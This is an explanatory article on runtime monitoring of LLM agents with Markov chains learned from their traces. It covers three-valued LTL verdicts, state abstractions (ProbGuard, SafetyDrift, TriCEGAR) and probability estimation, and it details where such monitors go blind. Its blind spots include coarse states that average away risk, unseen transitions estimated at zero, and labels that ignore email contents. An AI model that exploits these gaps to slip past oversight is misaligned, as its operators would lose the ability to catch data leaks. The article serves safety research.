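# Runtime verification of LLM agents with probabilistic models learned from their traces

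## Agents, traces and runtime verification

Runtime verification checks software while it runs. A program called a monitor reads a record of what the system has done so far and compares it with a precisely stated requirement. Engineers have long used the technique on conventional software and on machines such as drones, and more recently on large language model (LLM) agents. In these agents, an LLM carries out a task by choosing a series of actions, such as opening files, searching databases or sending messages. Some monitors report when an agent has broken a requirement. Others estimate how likely the agent is to break one later in the same run, using a probabilistic model, usually a Markov chain, fitted to records of earlier runs.

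Runtime verification is attractive for agents because some of their actions, such as sending an email to a stranger, are hard to undo. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safety in LLM agents. They rank runtime monitoring as the most mature means of enforcement, but find that monitoring's guarantees cover only a single step or a short stretch of a run. Modeling how runs tend to continue is one attempt to predict further ahead.

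### The agent loop and what a monitor sees

A language model on its own produces only text. Developers turn it into an agent by placing it in a loop with an ordinary program. That program sends the model the task, a list of tools and the history of the run. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request such as "read this file" or "send this email". The program executes the call, adds the result to the history and sends the history back to the model. The loop continues until the model returns a final answer instead of another call. Since models usually pick their output with some randomness, the same task can lead to different sequences of calls.

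Suppose a company asks an agent to report on customer feedback. The agent reads a file of customer records, writes a summary and emails it to an address outside the company. A policy is a stated requirement on what the agent may do, and this company's policy is that no customer data may leave the company. A violation is an event or state in which the agent breaks the policy. This run contains a violation if the summary quotes complaints with names and phone numbers, but not if it only mentions late deliveries in March.

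The trace of a run is the sequence of the agent's actions and the results it received. During the run, the monitor has only a partial trace. After the first step, for instance, it has the call that opened the customer file and the contents that came back. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) formalise the monitor's external view by treating the LLM as a black box. At step t, the system receives an input i_t and produces an output o_t, which depends on the whole history (i_1, o_1, …, i_t). The monitor reads these inputs and outputs and needs no access to the model's weights or source code.

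Raw text is too unwieldy for a formal requirement, so Alamdari and colleagues put a labelling function between the trace and the monitor. The function takes the history and returns the simple statements that are true at that point, such as "the agent has read customer data" or "the agent has emailed someone outside the company". Some labels need only a few lines of code, such as a check for whether an address ends in the company's domain. Checking whether a summary contains customer data is harder and may require a classifier or another LLM.

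Those labels can be wrong. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) consider components that fail with some probability each time they run, such as a detector of personal data. They compute an upper bound on the probability of a policy violation, and the bound holds however the errors are correlated. Sometimes the trace lacks the necessary information. If the company's log keeps only the names of the tools, the harmless report and the leaking one leave the same trace. More generally, Bollig (2026) explains in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* that if a faulty execution and a faultless one look identical to the observer, further observation cannot distinguish them. Even with complete logs and perfect labels, a monitor cannot determine how the run will continue.

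### True, false and inconclusive

The classical theory of runtime verification is largely about that ignorance of the future. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, write requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about the order of events. G p means that p holds at every step, F p that p holds at some step, and p U q that q eventually happens and p holds until then. The company's policy becomes G ¬leak, "at every step, no leak". Bauer and colleagues show how to translate a requirement automatically into a small state machine that reads the trace event by event and returns one of three verdicts:

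- false, if no continuation of the trace could satisfy the requirement;
- true, if every continuation would satisfy it;
- inconclusive, in all other cases.

Their own example comes from C++ programming. A program must not start a thread (a parallel strand of execution) before it has finished initialising, which in LTL is ¬spawn U init. The monitor's verdict starts as inconclusive. It changes to false if a thread starts first, or to true if initialisation finishes first, and later events cannot alter it.

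The customer-data policy is less obliging, as the example run shows.

| Trace so far | Can the run still break the policy? | Can it still keep the policy? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action yet | yes | yes | inconclusive |
| Agent has read the customer file | yes | yes | inconclusive |
| Agent has written a summary with customers' names | yes | yes | inconclusive |
| Agent has emailed that summary outside | it already has | no | false |

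The verdict true never appears while the agent is running, because an email with customer data could always come next. Bollig shows that this holds for every requirement of the form G p: a finite trace can refute it but never confirm it. A finite trace can confirm F p but never refute it, and can neither confirm nor refute G F p ("p happens again and again"). The theory assumes infinite executions, but agent runs end. Once this one has ended without a leak, the company can say that the agent kept the policy, but it can no longer steer the run.

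So the same verdict applies to an agent that has done nothing and an agent that has just drafted an email full of phone numbers. A monitor that sits between the model and its tools can do slightly better, since it can inspect the email call before the program executes it. In other settings, checking just before a violation is too late. Wang, Wei and colleagues, who built the agent monitor ProbGuard (2025), describe a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If the agent goes out to fetch a parcel, the verdict stays inconclusive for ten minutes because the requirement has not yet been broken. During that time, the agent is losing its chance to turn back, switch the stove off remotely or ask a person for help.

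Classical monitors are often undecided because the theory counts every conceivable continuation as possible. Knowledge about the system can rule some of them out. In one of Bollig's examples, the system signals either an error or a recovery, exactly once, and then continues without incident. A monitor with this description can return true for "no error ever occurs" as soon as it receives the recovery signal, which a classical monitor can never do. Nobody has such a description of an LLM agent, but developers can use traces of its past runs to estimate which continuations are common and which are rare.

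### Fixed rules and analysis before deployment

A three-valued monitor applies a fixed rule, which is a condition that someone writes in advance and a program checks against actions or traces without a learned model. A fixed rule can concern a single action or an order of events. Alamdari and colleagues give examples of both, such as a ban on transactions above $10,000 without human authorisation and a ban on shipping a product before the customer's payment is confirmed. LTL is one of many languages for such rules, and *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) proposes runtime verification for agents that does not depend on any single formalism.

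In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), the monitor appends each event it observes to the trace and evaluates every rule on the extended trace. If a rule returns false, the monitor pauses the agent, rolls back its work or hands the case to a person. If the result is inconclusive, the monitor increases a counter and waits for the next event. The term "static rule checking" can mislead, because the monitor checks these fixed rules during the run.

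Analysis before deployment works on a description of the system, without running it. In its best-known form, model checking, an algorithm checks whether every execution of a model satisfies the requirement. Bauer and colleagues note that this requires a precise description of the system, and that the system can have too many states to search. Some parts of an agent suit this kind of analysis. *Agentproof* (2026), for example, addresses the static verification of workflow graphs, the maps of steps through which a developer routes an agent. Such an analysis could show whether the feedback agent's workflow contains a path from the customer file to an outside email. It probably does, since the task requires one, but the analysis could not determine whether next Tuesday's summary will contain a name. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) accordingly treats monitoring as a way to close the gap that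 static testing leaves once systems adapt in the field, but not as a substitute for the evidence that developers gather beforehand.

Fixed rules have their own difficulties. In the feedback agent example, the company could forbid all outside email after the agent has read a customer file. That rule acts early, but it also blocks the harmless report. The company could instead forbid only outside emails that contain customer data. This allows the harmless report, but the rule acts at the last possible step and relies entirely on the detector. The verdict from a fixed rule does have a clear meaning. Alamdari and colleagues prove that, given perfect labels, their monitor returns false only when no continuation could satisfy the requirement. A monitor that estimates probabilities warns earlier but lacks that certainty.

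### Markov chains

The estimate requires a model of how runs continue. A Markov chain is one such model. It has a finite set of states and fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. The probabilities out of each state add up to 1 and depend only on that state. This kind of chain is called a discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC) because time advances in steps. For an agent, one step could be one tool call.

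Suppose the feedback agent has only two states, *inside* (all customer data is still in the company) and *leaked*. At each step from *inside*, the agent moves to *leaked* with probability 0.05 and stays in *inside* with probability 0.95. Once it enters *leaked*, it never leaves, so *leaked* is called an absorbing state. The agent avoids a leak for n steps with probability 0.95ⁿ, so the probability of a leak within n steps is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This is 5% for one step, 9.75% for two and about 40% for ten.

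With no limit on the number of steps, the probability of a leak is 100%, because a chain that can leak at every step and never finishes will eventually leak. A useful model therefore needs either a limit on the number of steps or another absorbing state for runs that finish safely. The violation risk is the probability, under such a model, that the run reaches a violation. The monitor intervenes when this risk exceeds the risk limit, which the operator chooses.

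A Markov decision process (MDP) adds choices to a Markov chain, so the probabilities of the next state depend on both the current state and the action the agent takes there. For example, in the state *inside*, the agent can either save a file internally, which never leaks anything, or email someone outside, which leaks customer data with probability 0.3. If it emails at one step in six, on average, it leaks with probability 0.3 × 1/6 = 0.05 per step. Fixing the frequency of each action turns the MDP back into the chain above. The MDP also gives the risk for other action frequencies, such as 0.3 per step for an agent that always emails outside and zero for one that never does.

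Probabilistic model checking computes the exact probability that a probabilistic model satisfies a temporal requirement. Ordinary model checking of the two-state chain against G ¬leak returns "no", since some executions leak. Probabilistic model checking instead gives the probability that the requirement holds over ten steps, which is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. ProbGuard uses this method to compute the probability that the run will stay safe from the current state onwards, and intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold. The computed probability is exact for the chain, but it will be inaccurate for the agent if 0.05 is a poor estimate of the agent's chance of leaking at each step.

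Alamdari and colleagues define a predictive monitor as any program that takes the history of a run and returns the probability that a given pattern of verdicts will appear in the current and next k steps. They estimate this probability by sampling several possible next outputs from the LLM and counting how many lead to the pattern. A learned Markov chain instead uses statistics from past runs. This avoids the extra LLM calls, but it works only to the extent that the new run resembles the old ones.

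### Learned monitors before LLM agents

Researchers learned such models from traces before anyone did so for LLM agents. Earlier methods for predicting violations relied on a model of the system or on its source code. In *Runtime verification in uncertain environment based on probabilistic model learning*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022) sought to predict violations in systems that offer neither, and in environments that nobody can model in advance. Before them, Stoller and colleagues had used a hidden Markov model to let a monitor work from fewer observations, and a system called Adaptive Runtime Verification had estimated which monitored objects were most likely to violate a property soon, so that it could allocate more of the monitoring budget to them.

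In a hidden Markov model, the observer cannot see the states, only signals that each state emits with certain probabilities. Zhou and colleagues extracted sequences of events from the logs of simulated drone flights, joined them into one long sequence with artificial start and end states, and fitted a hidden Markov model to it with the forward-backward algorithm. They then turned the model into a Markov chain and combined it with an automaton for the requirement, so that they could calculate the probability that the requirement will hold from each combined state. In one example, they simulated 10,000 flights and tracked whether the drone was within 100 metres of its destination and whether it was sending its position to the control tower. Each hidden state in the learned model produced one particular signal about 97% of the time or more, so a plain Markov chain over the observed events would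 have been much the same.

Zhou and colleagues compared the learned monitor with a three-valued monitor on a requirement about abnormal instructions. The drone must not accept one during a critical task, and a critical task that is not under way must not begin. They checked 200 traces of 1,000 steps each. The three-valued monitor returned false for 60 traces and inconclusive for the other 140. The learned monitor ended at a probability of 0 for the same 60 and at 1 for the other 140. At the start of a run, it estimated a 72.59% probability that the requirement would hold, and the requirement held in 70% of the traces. With 200 traces, chance alone shifts such a share by about three percentage points, so the difference between the two figures is within the range expected from chance.

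The 140 probabilities of 1 require more caution. They mean that the learned chain contains no further path to a violation, but a chain learned from simulated flights can lack a path because no simulated flight took it. The three-valued monitor did not return the verdict true for those traces because its verdicts do not rely on any assumption about what the drone will do next.

This treatment suits an LLM agent because its developers can record its runs but cannot work out the probabilities of its next actions from its code. The drone was easier to describe, since its two yes-or-no events have only four combinations, each of which can serve as a state. The feedback agent's trace contains a customer file, a free-text summary and an email, and no two runs will produce exactly the same three. Someone has to decide which of these differences matter before counting how often one state follows another.

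## Turning a trace into states

The abstraction is a function that maps the agent's detailed situation (the files it has opened, the text it has written, the results it has received) to one of finitely many abstract states. Once each step of the recorded traces has an abstract state, developers can learn a Markov chain largely by counting the transitions between states.

Too many states are as harmful as too few. If every distinct history has its own state, no information is lost, but most histories occur only once, so there is almost nothing to count. With a single state called "running" for all situations, there is plenty to count, but every run gets the same risk figure at every step. Useful abstractions are somewhere in between. ProbGuard and SafetyDrift define the states from knowledge of what is dangerous, while TriCEGAR and a method by Cho and colleagues derive them from the traces.

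### Yes/no conditions from the safety requirement

In ProbGuard, Wang and colleagues describe a situation with a list of predicates, conditions that are each true or false at any moment. The abstract state is the list of their truth values. With n predicates there are up to 2ⁿ states, so three predicates give at most 8 states and ten give at most 1,024.

ProbGuard's rule about the unattended stove uses three predicates: the stove is on, the agent is in the kitchen, and the agent has been away for at least the permitted time T. The violation is the combination "stove on, agent not in the kitchen, time exceeded". ProbGuard removes combinations that make no sense. For instance, if the clock only measures time outside the kitchen, the agent cannot be in the kitchen with the time exceeded, which leaves six of the eight states. ProbGuard also removes impossible transitions, such as a self-driving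 car reaching its destination after it has collided. Developers have to write these constraints for each domain, which took about 200 lines of Python for household agents and 250 for cars.

ProbGuard's learning algorithm takes its predicates from the safety requirement. The states therefore always contain enough information to recognise a violation, but they may not contain enough to predict one. Suppose the feedback agent's requirement is "never send an outside email that contains customer data", with one predicate for sending an outside email and another for customer data in the email. Both are false until the agent makes the email call, so an agent that has just read the customer file is in the same state as one that has done nothing. To distinguish them, the expert who writes the requirement would have to add a predicate such as "the customer file has been read", and each added predicate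 can double the number of states. Wang and colleagues list better ways of discovering predicates as future work.

The stove example has a similar gap. Its third predicate only changes when the time runs out, so an agent that left the kitchen one minute ago is in the same state as one that left nine minutes ago. For traffic rules with deadlines, Wang and colleagues add a countdown to the state. One rule requires a car to start moving within 100 control cycles (ten seconds) of a green light with a clear road, and the combined state includes the number of cycles left. A countdown would also work for the stove, but it would add many more states.

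### Data exposure, tool power and reversibility

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, use one set of states for every task. Each state is a triple:

- data exposure: the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far (none, public, internal, sensitive or credentials);
- tool power: the most powerful kind of tool it has used so far (reading, writing files, running code or using the network);
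- reversibility: whether its actions can be undone fully, partially or not at all.

This gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 states. The first two components never decrease, because the monitor keeps the highest value reached so far in the run. Once the feedback agent has read the customer file, its data exposure remains "sensitive" even if the agent spends the next ten steps reading public web pages. Dhodapkar and Pishori describe the third component, reversibility, as a property of the agent's cumulative actions, but their update formula uses only the value for the latest action.

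Twelve rules then map each triple to one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. The monitor goes through the rules in order and applies the first one that matches. With plausible ratings for each tool, the feedback run looks like this:

| Step | Data exposure | Tool power | Reversibility | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | reading | full | safe |
| Reads the customer file | sensitive | reading | full | mild |
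| Writes the summary | sensitive | writing files | partial | mild |
| Emails the summary outside | sensitive | network | irreversible | violated |

The rules classify 27 of the 60 triples as safe, 14 as mild, 10 as elevated, 7 as critical and 2 as violated. Both violated triples combine network use and an irreversible action with sensitive data or credentials.

Fixed rules assign the triple in 85% of steps, based on the tool's name and the file's sensitivity. An LLM judge assigns it in the remaining steps, where the rules don't cover the tool or file. Neither the triple nor the risk level depends on the email's contents, such as whether the summary contains names, so the harmless report about late deliveries also ends in "violated". Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate for communication tasks.

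Keeping only the maxima also discards the order of events. Suppose the agent emails a greeting to a client and then reads the customer file. Its triple is now (sensitive data, network, fully reversible), which is critical. If the agent then deletes a temporary file, and the classifier rates deletion as irreversible, the rules return "violated" even though the agent hasn't sent any customer data.

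SafetyDrift's Markov chain has the five risk levels as its states, so it no longer distinguishes between triples with the same level. For example, an agent that has only read the customer file is at "mild", and so is an agent that has read an internal document and used the network. Sending one outside email takes the first agent to "violated", whereas reading the customer file takes the second to "critical". The chain still gives both agents the same probabilities of moving to each level. Dhodapkar and Pishori recover some of the lost detail by fitting a separate chain for each of four task categories, such as system administration or research and communication, which in effect adds the category to the state.

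Dhodapkar and Pishori also removed each component in turn and measured how often the model predicted the next state correctly. Without tool power, accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.4%. Without data exposure, it rose to 80.9%. They attribute the rise to the close correlation between the two components, because agents that access sensitive data usually move to a more powerful tool in the same step or the next. They still keep data exposure, since running code on public data is much less dangerous than running code with credentials. The rise is also weak evidence against keeping it, because removing a component merges states and makes the next one easier to predict, and an abstraction with a single state would score 100%.

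### A decision tree learned from the logs

Developers must update hand-written states whenever the agent or its tools change. AgentGuard, an earlier monitor that learns an MDP while the agent runs, had this problem because developers had to write the rules that turned its logs into states. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) replaces those rules with a decision tree learned from traces.

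At each tool call, TriCEGAR records the tool, its inputs and results, and a snapshot of selected variables, such as the number of files written or whether the software tests have passed. Developers still choose which variables to record. The decision tree sorts the snapshots using yes/no questions, such as "has the agent written any files?". Each endpoint of the tree is an abstract state shared by all the snapshots that reach it.

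The algorithm chooses the conditions by information gain, which measures how much a condition reduces uncertainty about the agent's next tool call. The measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the possible next calls have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

Entropy is 0 when the next call is always the same and 1 when two calls are equally common. The information gain is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy of the two groups after it, weighted by their sizes.

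Take ten snapshots from a coding agent. In five of them, the agent's next call runs the tests, and in the other five it commits the code, which means saving it to the project's permanent record. The entropy is 1 bit. Suppose the tests have already passed in exactly the five snapshots that precede a commit. Splitting on "tests passed" produces two groups of five, each with only one kind of next call and an entropy of 0, so the gain is 1 bit. Now suppose another condition puts three "test" snapshots and two "commit" snapshots on one side, and two and three on the other. Each group has an entropy of

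−(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4) ≈ 0.97 bits,

and the gain is only 0.03 bits. The algorithm therefore splits on "tests passed". It repeats the procedure within each group and stops when no condition gains more than a set minimum.

The next tool call is a convenient target because every log contains it and nobody has to label which runs went wrong, but it is only loosely related to risk. If the feedback agent emails its summary whether or not it contains names, a variable recording the presence of names has zero information gain. The tree would therefore put the harmless and dangerous drafts in the same state. Koohestani and colleagues mention in their appendix that snapshots could instead be sorted by whether the run eventually violates the requirement, but their prototype uses the next tool call. The prototype also cannot yet split on the meaning of free text, so the log would need a separate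 variable for the presence of names.

A further difficulty is that the probabilities in an MDP describe what follows each action, and snapshots that lead to the same choice of tool may not lead to the same results from that tool.

TriCEGAR is named after counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, an established method for repairing states that are too coarse. Merging can create paths that no run took. For example, suppose the tree puts all drafts in one state, and some drafts based on the customer file led to leaks. The model then also contains a path from a public product page through "draft" to a leak. The planned refinement step would detect that no recorded trace supports this path and split the "draft" state. Koohestani and colleagues designed this step but did not implement it. Their prototype only rebuilds the tree periodically from newer traces. In a small test on unusual runs,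 the prototype raised many false alarms, which they attribute to states that were too coarse.

### One state for each activity

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler construction. It first reduces each message in a trace to an activity, usually the name of the tool the agent called. It then arranges the activity sequences of all runs in a tree, where two runs share a path until they differ. Each node represents a prefix, or possible beginning of a run. Finally, it merges all prefixes that end in the same activity.

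One example from Cho and colleagues is the sequence user, search, edit, search, execute. The tree has two points for "search", one after the user's message and one after the edit. Merging turns them into a single state, so the steps from search to edit and back become a loop. The merged model always has one state per activity plus a start state. Cho and colleagues applied the method to twelve public datasets with 6 to 42 activities, which gave models with 7 to 43 states.

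Merging allows the model to follow new runs. An unmerged tree has no entry for a run that begins in an unfamiliar way, while the merged version can follow any sequence in which each pair of neighbouring activities has occurred before. Even so, on the eight labelled datasets of real traces, the merged models rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of the sequences that Cho and colleagues made by shuffling real runs.

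The small number of states also helps with prediction. Cho and colleagues measured the average uncertainty about the next activity in bits. Across five datasets, predicting from the overall frequencies of the activities left 2.44 bits of uncertainty, and knowing the current state reduced this to 0.93 bits. RPNI, an older algorithm for learning automata, did worse than the plain frequencies, at 3.40 bits. It produced between 382 and 59,510 states, most of which occurred too rarely for a reliable estimate.

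In one customer-service benchmark, a single model built from the traces of four LLMs contained a path for every run. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the tools and tasks shape the sequence of steps more than the choice of LLM does. But the test only covers which steps occur. Two LLMs can make the same transitions at very different rates, and a risk estimate depends on those rates.

The final step of the construction is less suitable for safety monitoring. Cho and colleagues delete any transition that occurs only once in the whole collection, unless it is the only way out of its state. This removes digressions, but it could also remove a leak that happened once in a thousand runs.

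### The Markov property

A chain over any of these states relies on the Markov property: given the present state, the earlier states make no difference to the probabilities of the next one. If sₜ is the state at step t, this means

P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, sₜ₋₁, …, s₀) = P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ).

Whether the Markov property holds depends as much on how the trace is abstracted into states as on the agent. If each state contains the complete history, the property always holds, because no past information is left out. If states are shorter descriptions, it holds only if they keep everything in the past that affects the future.

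A state description can hide risk if it omits relevant history. Suppose the feedback agent's state records only the last tool call, as in the construction by Cho and colleagues, with an extra state for a leak. In 100 recorded runs, the agent has just written a summary, after reading the customer file in 50 runs and a public product page in the other 50. In the next step, the agent leaks customer data in 15 of the customer-file runs and none of the product-page runs. The actual shares are therefore 30% and 0%, but the chain has only one state for "wrote a summary", so it estimates a risk of 15% for every run. With a risk limit of 20%, the monitor would not intervene in any of them.

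The state also needs to record whether the agent has read the customer file. This splits "wrote a summary" into two states, with a risk of 30% if the agent has read the file and 0% if it hasn't. SafetyDrift's data exposure component makes this distinction, and a suitable predicate would make it in ProbGuard. The 30% is still an average over summaries with and without names, which another predicate could separate. In practice, the Markov property holds to varying degrees, and developers have to decide when the remaining differences are small enough.

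In the construction used by Cho and colleagues, two traces with the same activities in a different order end in distinct states only if their last activities differ. Cho and colleagues omit this condition when they write that such traces end in distinct states. For example, a run in which the agent searches, reads the customer file and then writes a summary ends in the same state as one in which it reads the file, searches and then writes the summary.

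Another remedy is to let the probabilities depend on several recent states. A second-order chain uses the current state and the one before it, and a third-order chain uses the last three. Any second-order chain is equivalent to an ordinary chain whose states are pairs, so five states become 25. These chains still cover only recent events. If the feedback agent reads the customer file, searches three times and then writes the summary, the probabilities in a third-order chain over tool calls depend only on "search, search, write", which doesn't show that the agent read the file. A yes/no entry in the state for whether the agent has read the file would keep that information even after a hundred steps.

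### Testing the property on traces

Dhodapkar and Pishori compared chains of different orders on SafetyDrift's five risk levels. The first-order chain predicted the next level correctly 75.3% of the time, the second-order chain 81.6% and the third-order chain 83.6%. A chi-squared test, which checks whether such a pattern could plausibly be due to chance, rejected the first-order Markov property (p < 0.001). The current risk level therefore leaves out information about the past that helps predict the next one.

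Dhodapkar and Pishori nevertheless kept the first-order chain. On 72 test traces, a second-order version of the monitor detected no more violations and raised just as many false alarms. This can happen even when the second-order chain predicts the next level better, because the monitor only compares a risk figure with a limit, and its output doesn't change if the risk stays on the same side of that limit. But a test on 72 traces could easily miss a small difference, and the result applies to one choice of limit. Going from first to second order also removed about a quarter of the wrong predictions, which is more than the "modest" improvement they describe. This matters more to an operator who wants to read the risk figure as a probability than to one who only wants an alarm.

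Cho and colleagues report similar results. Their states leave 0.93 bits of uncertainty about the next activity, while a statistical model that uses the last seven activities leaves about 0.75. The last activity therefore contains most, but not all, of the predictable structure. However, a version that used two activities was slightly worse at predicting failed tasks.

Wang and colleagues call the Markov assumption a primary threat to the validity of ProbGuard's results, but they report no test of it. They reason that an abstraction that is incomplete or too coarse can bias the estimated probabilities.

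*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) makes such a test part of its method. It presents TraceToChain, a program that fits a Markov chain to agent traces to estimate how reliably the agent completes its tasks. The program describes each step by features such as the type of tool, any error code and whether the step is a retry, and then groups similar steps into clusters. Each cluster becomes a state, and the program chooses the number of clusters using a measure of how well separated they are. Two absorbing states represent success and failure.

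The program accepts the resulting chain only if it passes two checks. One compares a first-order with a second-order chain by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for each number it has to estimate. The difference is

ΔAIC = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁),

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-likelihoods of the two chains (higher values mean a better fit) and k₁ and k₂ are their numbers of free parameters. A positive difference favours the first-order chain. With five clusters and two outcomes, each row of a first-order chain has seven probabilities that must add up to 1, so six are free, which makes 5 × 6 = 30 in total. A full second-order chain has a row for each pair of clusters and 25 × 6 = 150 free probabilities. It has to improve the log-likelihood by more than 120 to justify the extra 120 parameters.

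TraceToChain's other check uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the distribution of step counts in successful runs with the distribution that the chain predicts. If either check fails, the paper advises against using the chain's reliability figures until someone has divided the traces into more uniform groups, chosen new features or switched to a richer model.

One check is not enough, because a chain can correctly predict how long runs take and still be wrong about what happens during them. In simulations, the program accepted the chain for all 30 collections of traces that came from a first-order chain. For 15 collections from a second-order chain, the test on the number of steps never rejected the first-order model, but the AIC comparison rejected it every time.

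In a further experiment, TraceToChain learned from 200 simulated traces for each of seven agent designs and predicted the results of 200 others. Its predictions for the share of runs that succeed within a given number of steps were off by at most 5.3 percentage points. However, all of these traces came from Markov chains with some added noise, so the experiment shows only that the program can recover a chain when there is one. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* says that this does not prove real agent traces are Markov, and leaves tests on raw benchmark traces to future work.

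The checks would also need adapting for a safety monitor. The test on the number of steps includes only successful runs, so it does not show whether the chain predicts violations at the right time. The AIC comparison looks back only to the previous state, so it could pass a chain even if a file the agent read twenty steps ago still affects the risk.

### Bounded and unbounded memory

How much of the past can matter depends on the agent's memory. *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) models an agent as a fixed control program with some form of memory and a random component, such as an LLM, that chooses among the permitted actions. The agent and its environment together produce a probability distribution over traces. An abstraction function with finitely many states turns this distribution into a finite probabilistic model that a model checker can analyse.

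They prove that, under explicit restrictions on memory access and control flow, the type of memory limits which traces are possible:

- If the memory is bounded, the possible traces form a regular language, which means that a machine with finitely many states can recognise exactly those traces.
- If the agent works by strict calls and returns, they form a context-free language. An example is an agent that hands a subtask to a second agent and resumes when it finishes, while the second may delegate in turn. Recognising such traces can require a stack to keep track of the unfinished calls.
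- If the agent can read and write unlimited memory, they form a recursively enumerable language, the class that covers anything a general computer can list. Some questions about such agents are undecidable, so no algorithm can answer them in every case.

These results let engineers reuse existing verification methods for the first two types of agent. But they concern which traces are possible, and a regular language can still require an enormous machine. An LLM's context window, the text it can consider at once, is a bounded memory. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), a window of only 1,000 tokens can hold 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ different texts. The proof shows that a finite machine exists for a bounded agent, but not that the machine is small enough to learn from a few hundred traces.

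## Learning the transition probabilities

Once the states are fixed, the simplest way to learn a Markov chain is to count transitions. If the traces contain nᵢ transitions out of state i, and nᵢⱼ of them lead to state j, the estimated probability of moving from i to j is nᵢⱼ/nᵢ. In ProbGuard's stove example, one state is "stove off, agent in the kitchen". The agent turns the stove on in 31 of the 184 transitions out of that state, so Wang and colleagues estimate the probability of this transition as 16.85%.

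The sample of 184 moves is too small to justify the decimals. A share p from n independent observations has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 2.8 percentage points here. The 95% interval therefore runs from roughly 11% to 22%, and halving its width would take four times as many moves. This interval also assumes the Markov property. If some runs are more likely than others to involve cooking, moves from the same run resemble each other, and 184 of them contain less information than 184 independent ones.

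### Transitions that no trace contains

A missing transition matters more than an error of five percentage points in an estimated probability. Suppose the feedback agent has written a summary of the customer file 30 times in the recorded runs and has never leaked data in the next step. The raw frequency of a leak is 0/30. But if the true probability were 1%, the chance of seeing no leak after 30 summaries would be 74%. Even if it were 9.5%, that chance would be 5%.

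A transition estimated at 0 also gives every path that contains it a probability of 0, because the probability of a path is the product of its transition probabilities. *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains* (Bazille, Genest and colleagues, 2020) points out that overlooking one unlikely transition can change the probability of reaching a state from 1 to 0. In the two-state chain for the feedback agent, for example, a leak is certain eventually, but if none of the recorded runs included one, the learned chain gives it a probability of 0.

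TriCEGAR has this weakness. Koohestani and colleagues use raw frequencies and treat unobserved transitions as absent, so that the model reflects only what the agent has done. They consider this suitable for detecting unusual runs but acknowledge that early estimates may be unstable. If the model is learned entirely from harmless runs, the estimated risk is zero in every state.

More traces help, but recording rare transitions takes many of them. Cho and colleagues calculate how many independent traces are enough to record every transition at least once. For a coding agent with 51 transitions, each of which appears in at least 1% of traces, about 693 traces are enough with 95% probability. If the rarest transition appeared in only one trace in a thousand, the same calculation would give almost 7,000 traces.

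The usual remedy is add-one smoothing, or Laplace smoothing, which adds one imaginary move to each possible successor before counting. If state i has kᵢ valid successors, the estimate becomes

P(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ).

A valid transition that never occurred in n visits now has probability 1/(n + k). After 30 visits to a state with four valid successors, this is 1/34, or 2.9%. ProbGuard uses this formula for household agents. The 31/184 in the stove example may already include the imaginary moves, since 30 out of 180 moves from a state with four valid successors would give exactly that fraction.

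The 2.9% comes from the formula, not from any recorded leak. In a long run where the agent returns to this state 20 times, the chain gives it a 45% probability of leaking. With 1,000 recorded leak-free visits instead of 30, the probability falls to 0.1% per visit and about 2% over 20 visits. Smoothing therefore makes a monitor more cautious where data is scarce, which may be appropriate for a dangerous action but can also cause false alarms.

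The result also depends on which successors count as valid. Cho and colleagues smooth over all of an agent's activities. If there are 24 activities and a state has 30 visits but only two observed successors, the other 22 activities together receive 22/54, or 41%, of the probability. ProbGuard adds imaginary moves only to transitions that its hand-written constraints allow, so less probability goes to impossible events. But if those constraints wrongly exclude a transition, the formula gives it probability zero even if it appears in the traces.

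Smoothing also works only if the model includes the violation state. Wang and colleagues describe the model's states as all combinations of the predicates' truth values, but their pseudocode adds only states that appear in traces. If the program follows the pseudocode, a violation that no trace has reached still gets a risk of zero.

### AgentGuard and online learning

Wang and colleagues collect ProbGuard's traces before deployment and don't update the chain while the agent is in use. Koohestani (2025) proposes AgentGuard, which learns the model during deployment instead. AgentGuard is a layer on top of an agent framework, a software library for building agents. It has four parts: an event logger, a program that learns an MDP from the events, a model checker, and a dashboard that can also trigger a response.

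Koohestani illustrates the design with RepairAgent, an LLM agent that fixes software bugs using 14 tools. The developer first writes a configuration file that lists the states, the actions and the properties to check. The states include "understand the bug", "collect information", "try to fix the bug", and end states for success and failure. The actions correspond to the agent's tools. The developer also adds a function call to the agent's code so that every tool use produces an event of the form "state, action, next state".

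These events enter a queue. A background process takes them out one by one and updates its counts. For every state s and action a, it estimates the probability of each next state s′ as the share of past uses of a in s that led to s′. For example, after the agent runs tests, they might pass, fail or time out. The process periodically passes the MDP to Storm, a probabilistic model checker, which computes the properties in the configuration file. AgentGuard prints the results and can call a function the developer chooses if a value crosses a limit.

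For RepairAgent, one such property is the probability of eventually fixing the bug. If this probability is low, an operator might intervene or use the computing budget on another bug. Another property is the expected number of cycles until the agent finishes. A very high number may mean that the agent is repeating the same steps without making progress. Koohestani also suggests checking the probability that the agent never attempts a fix.

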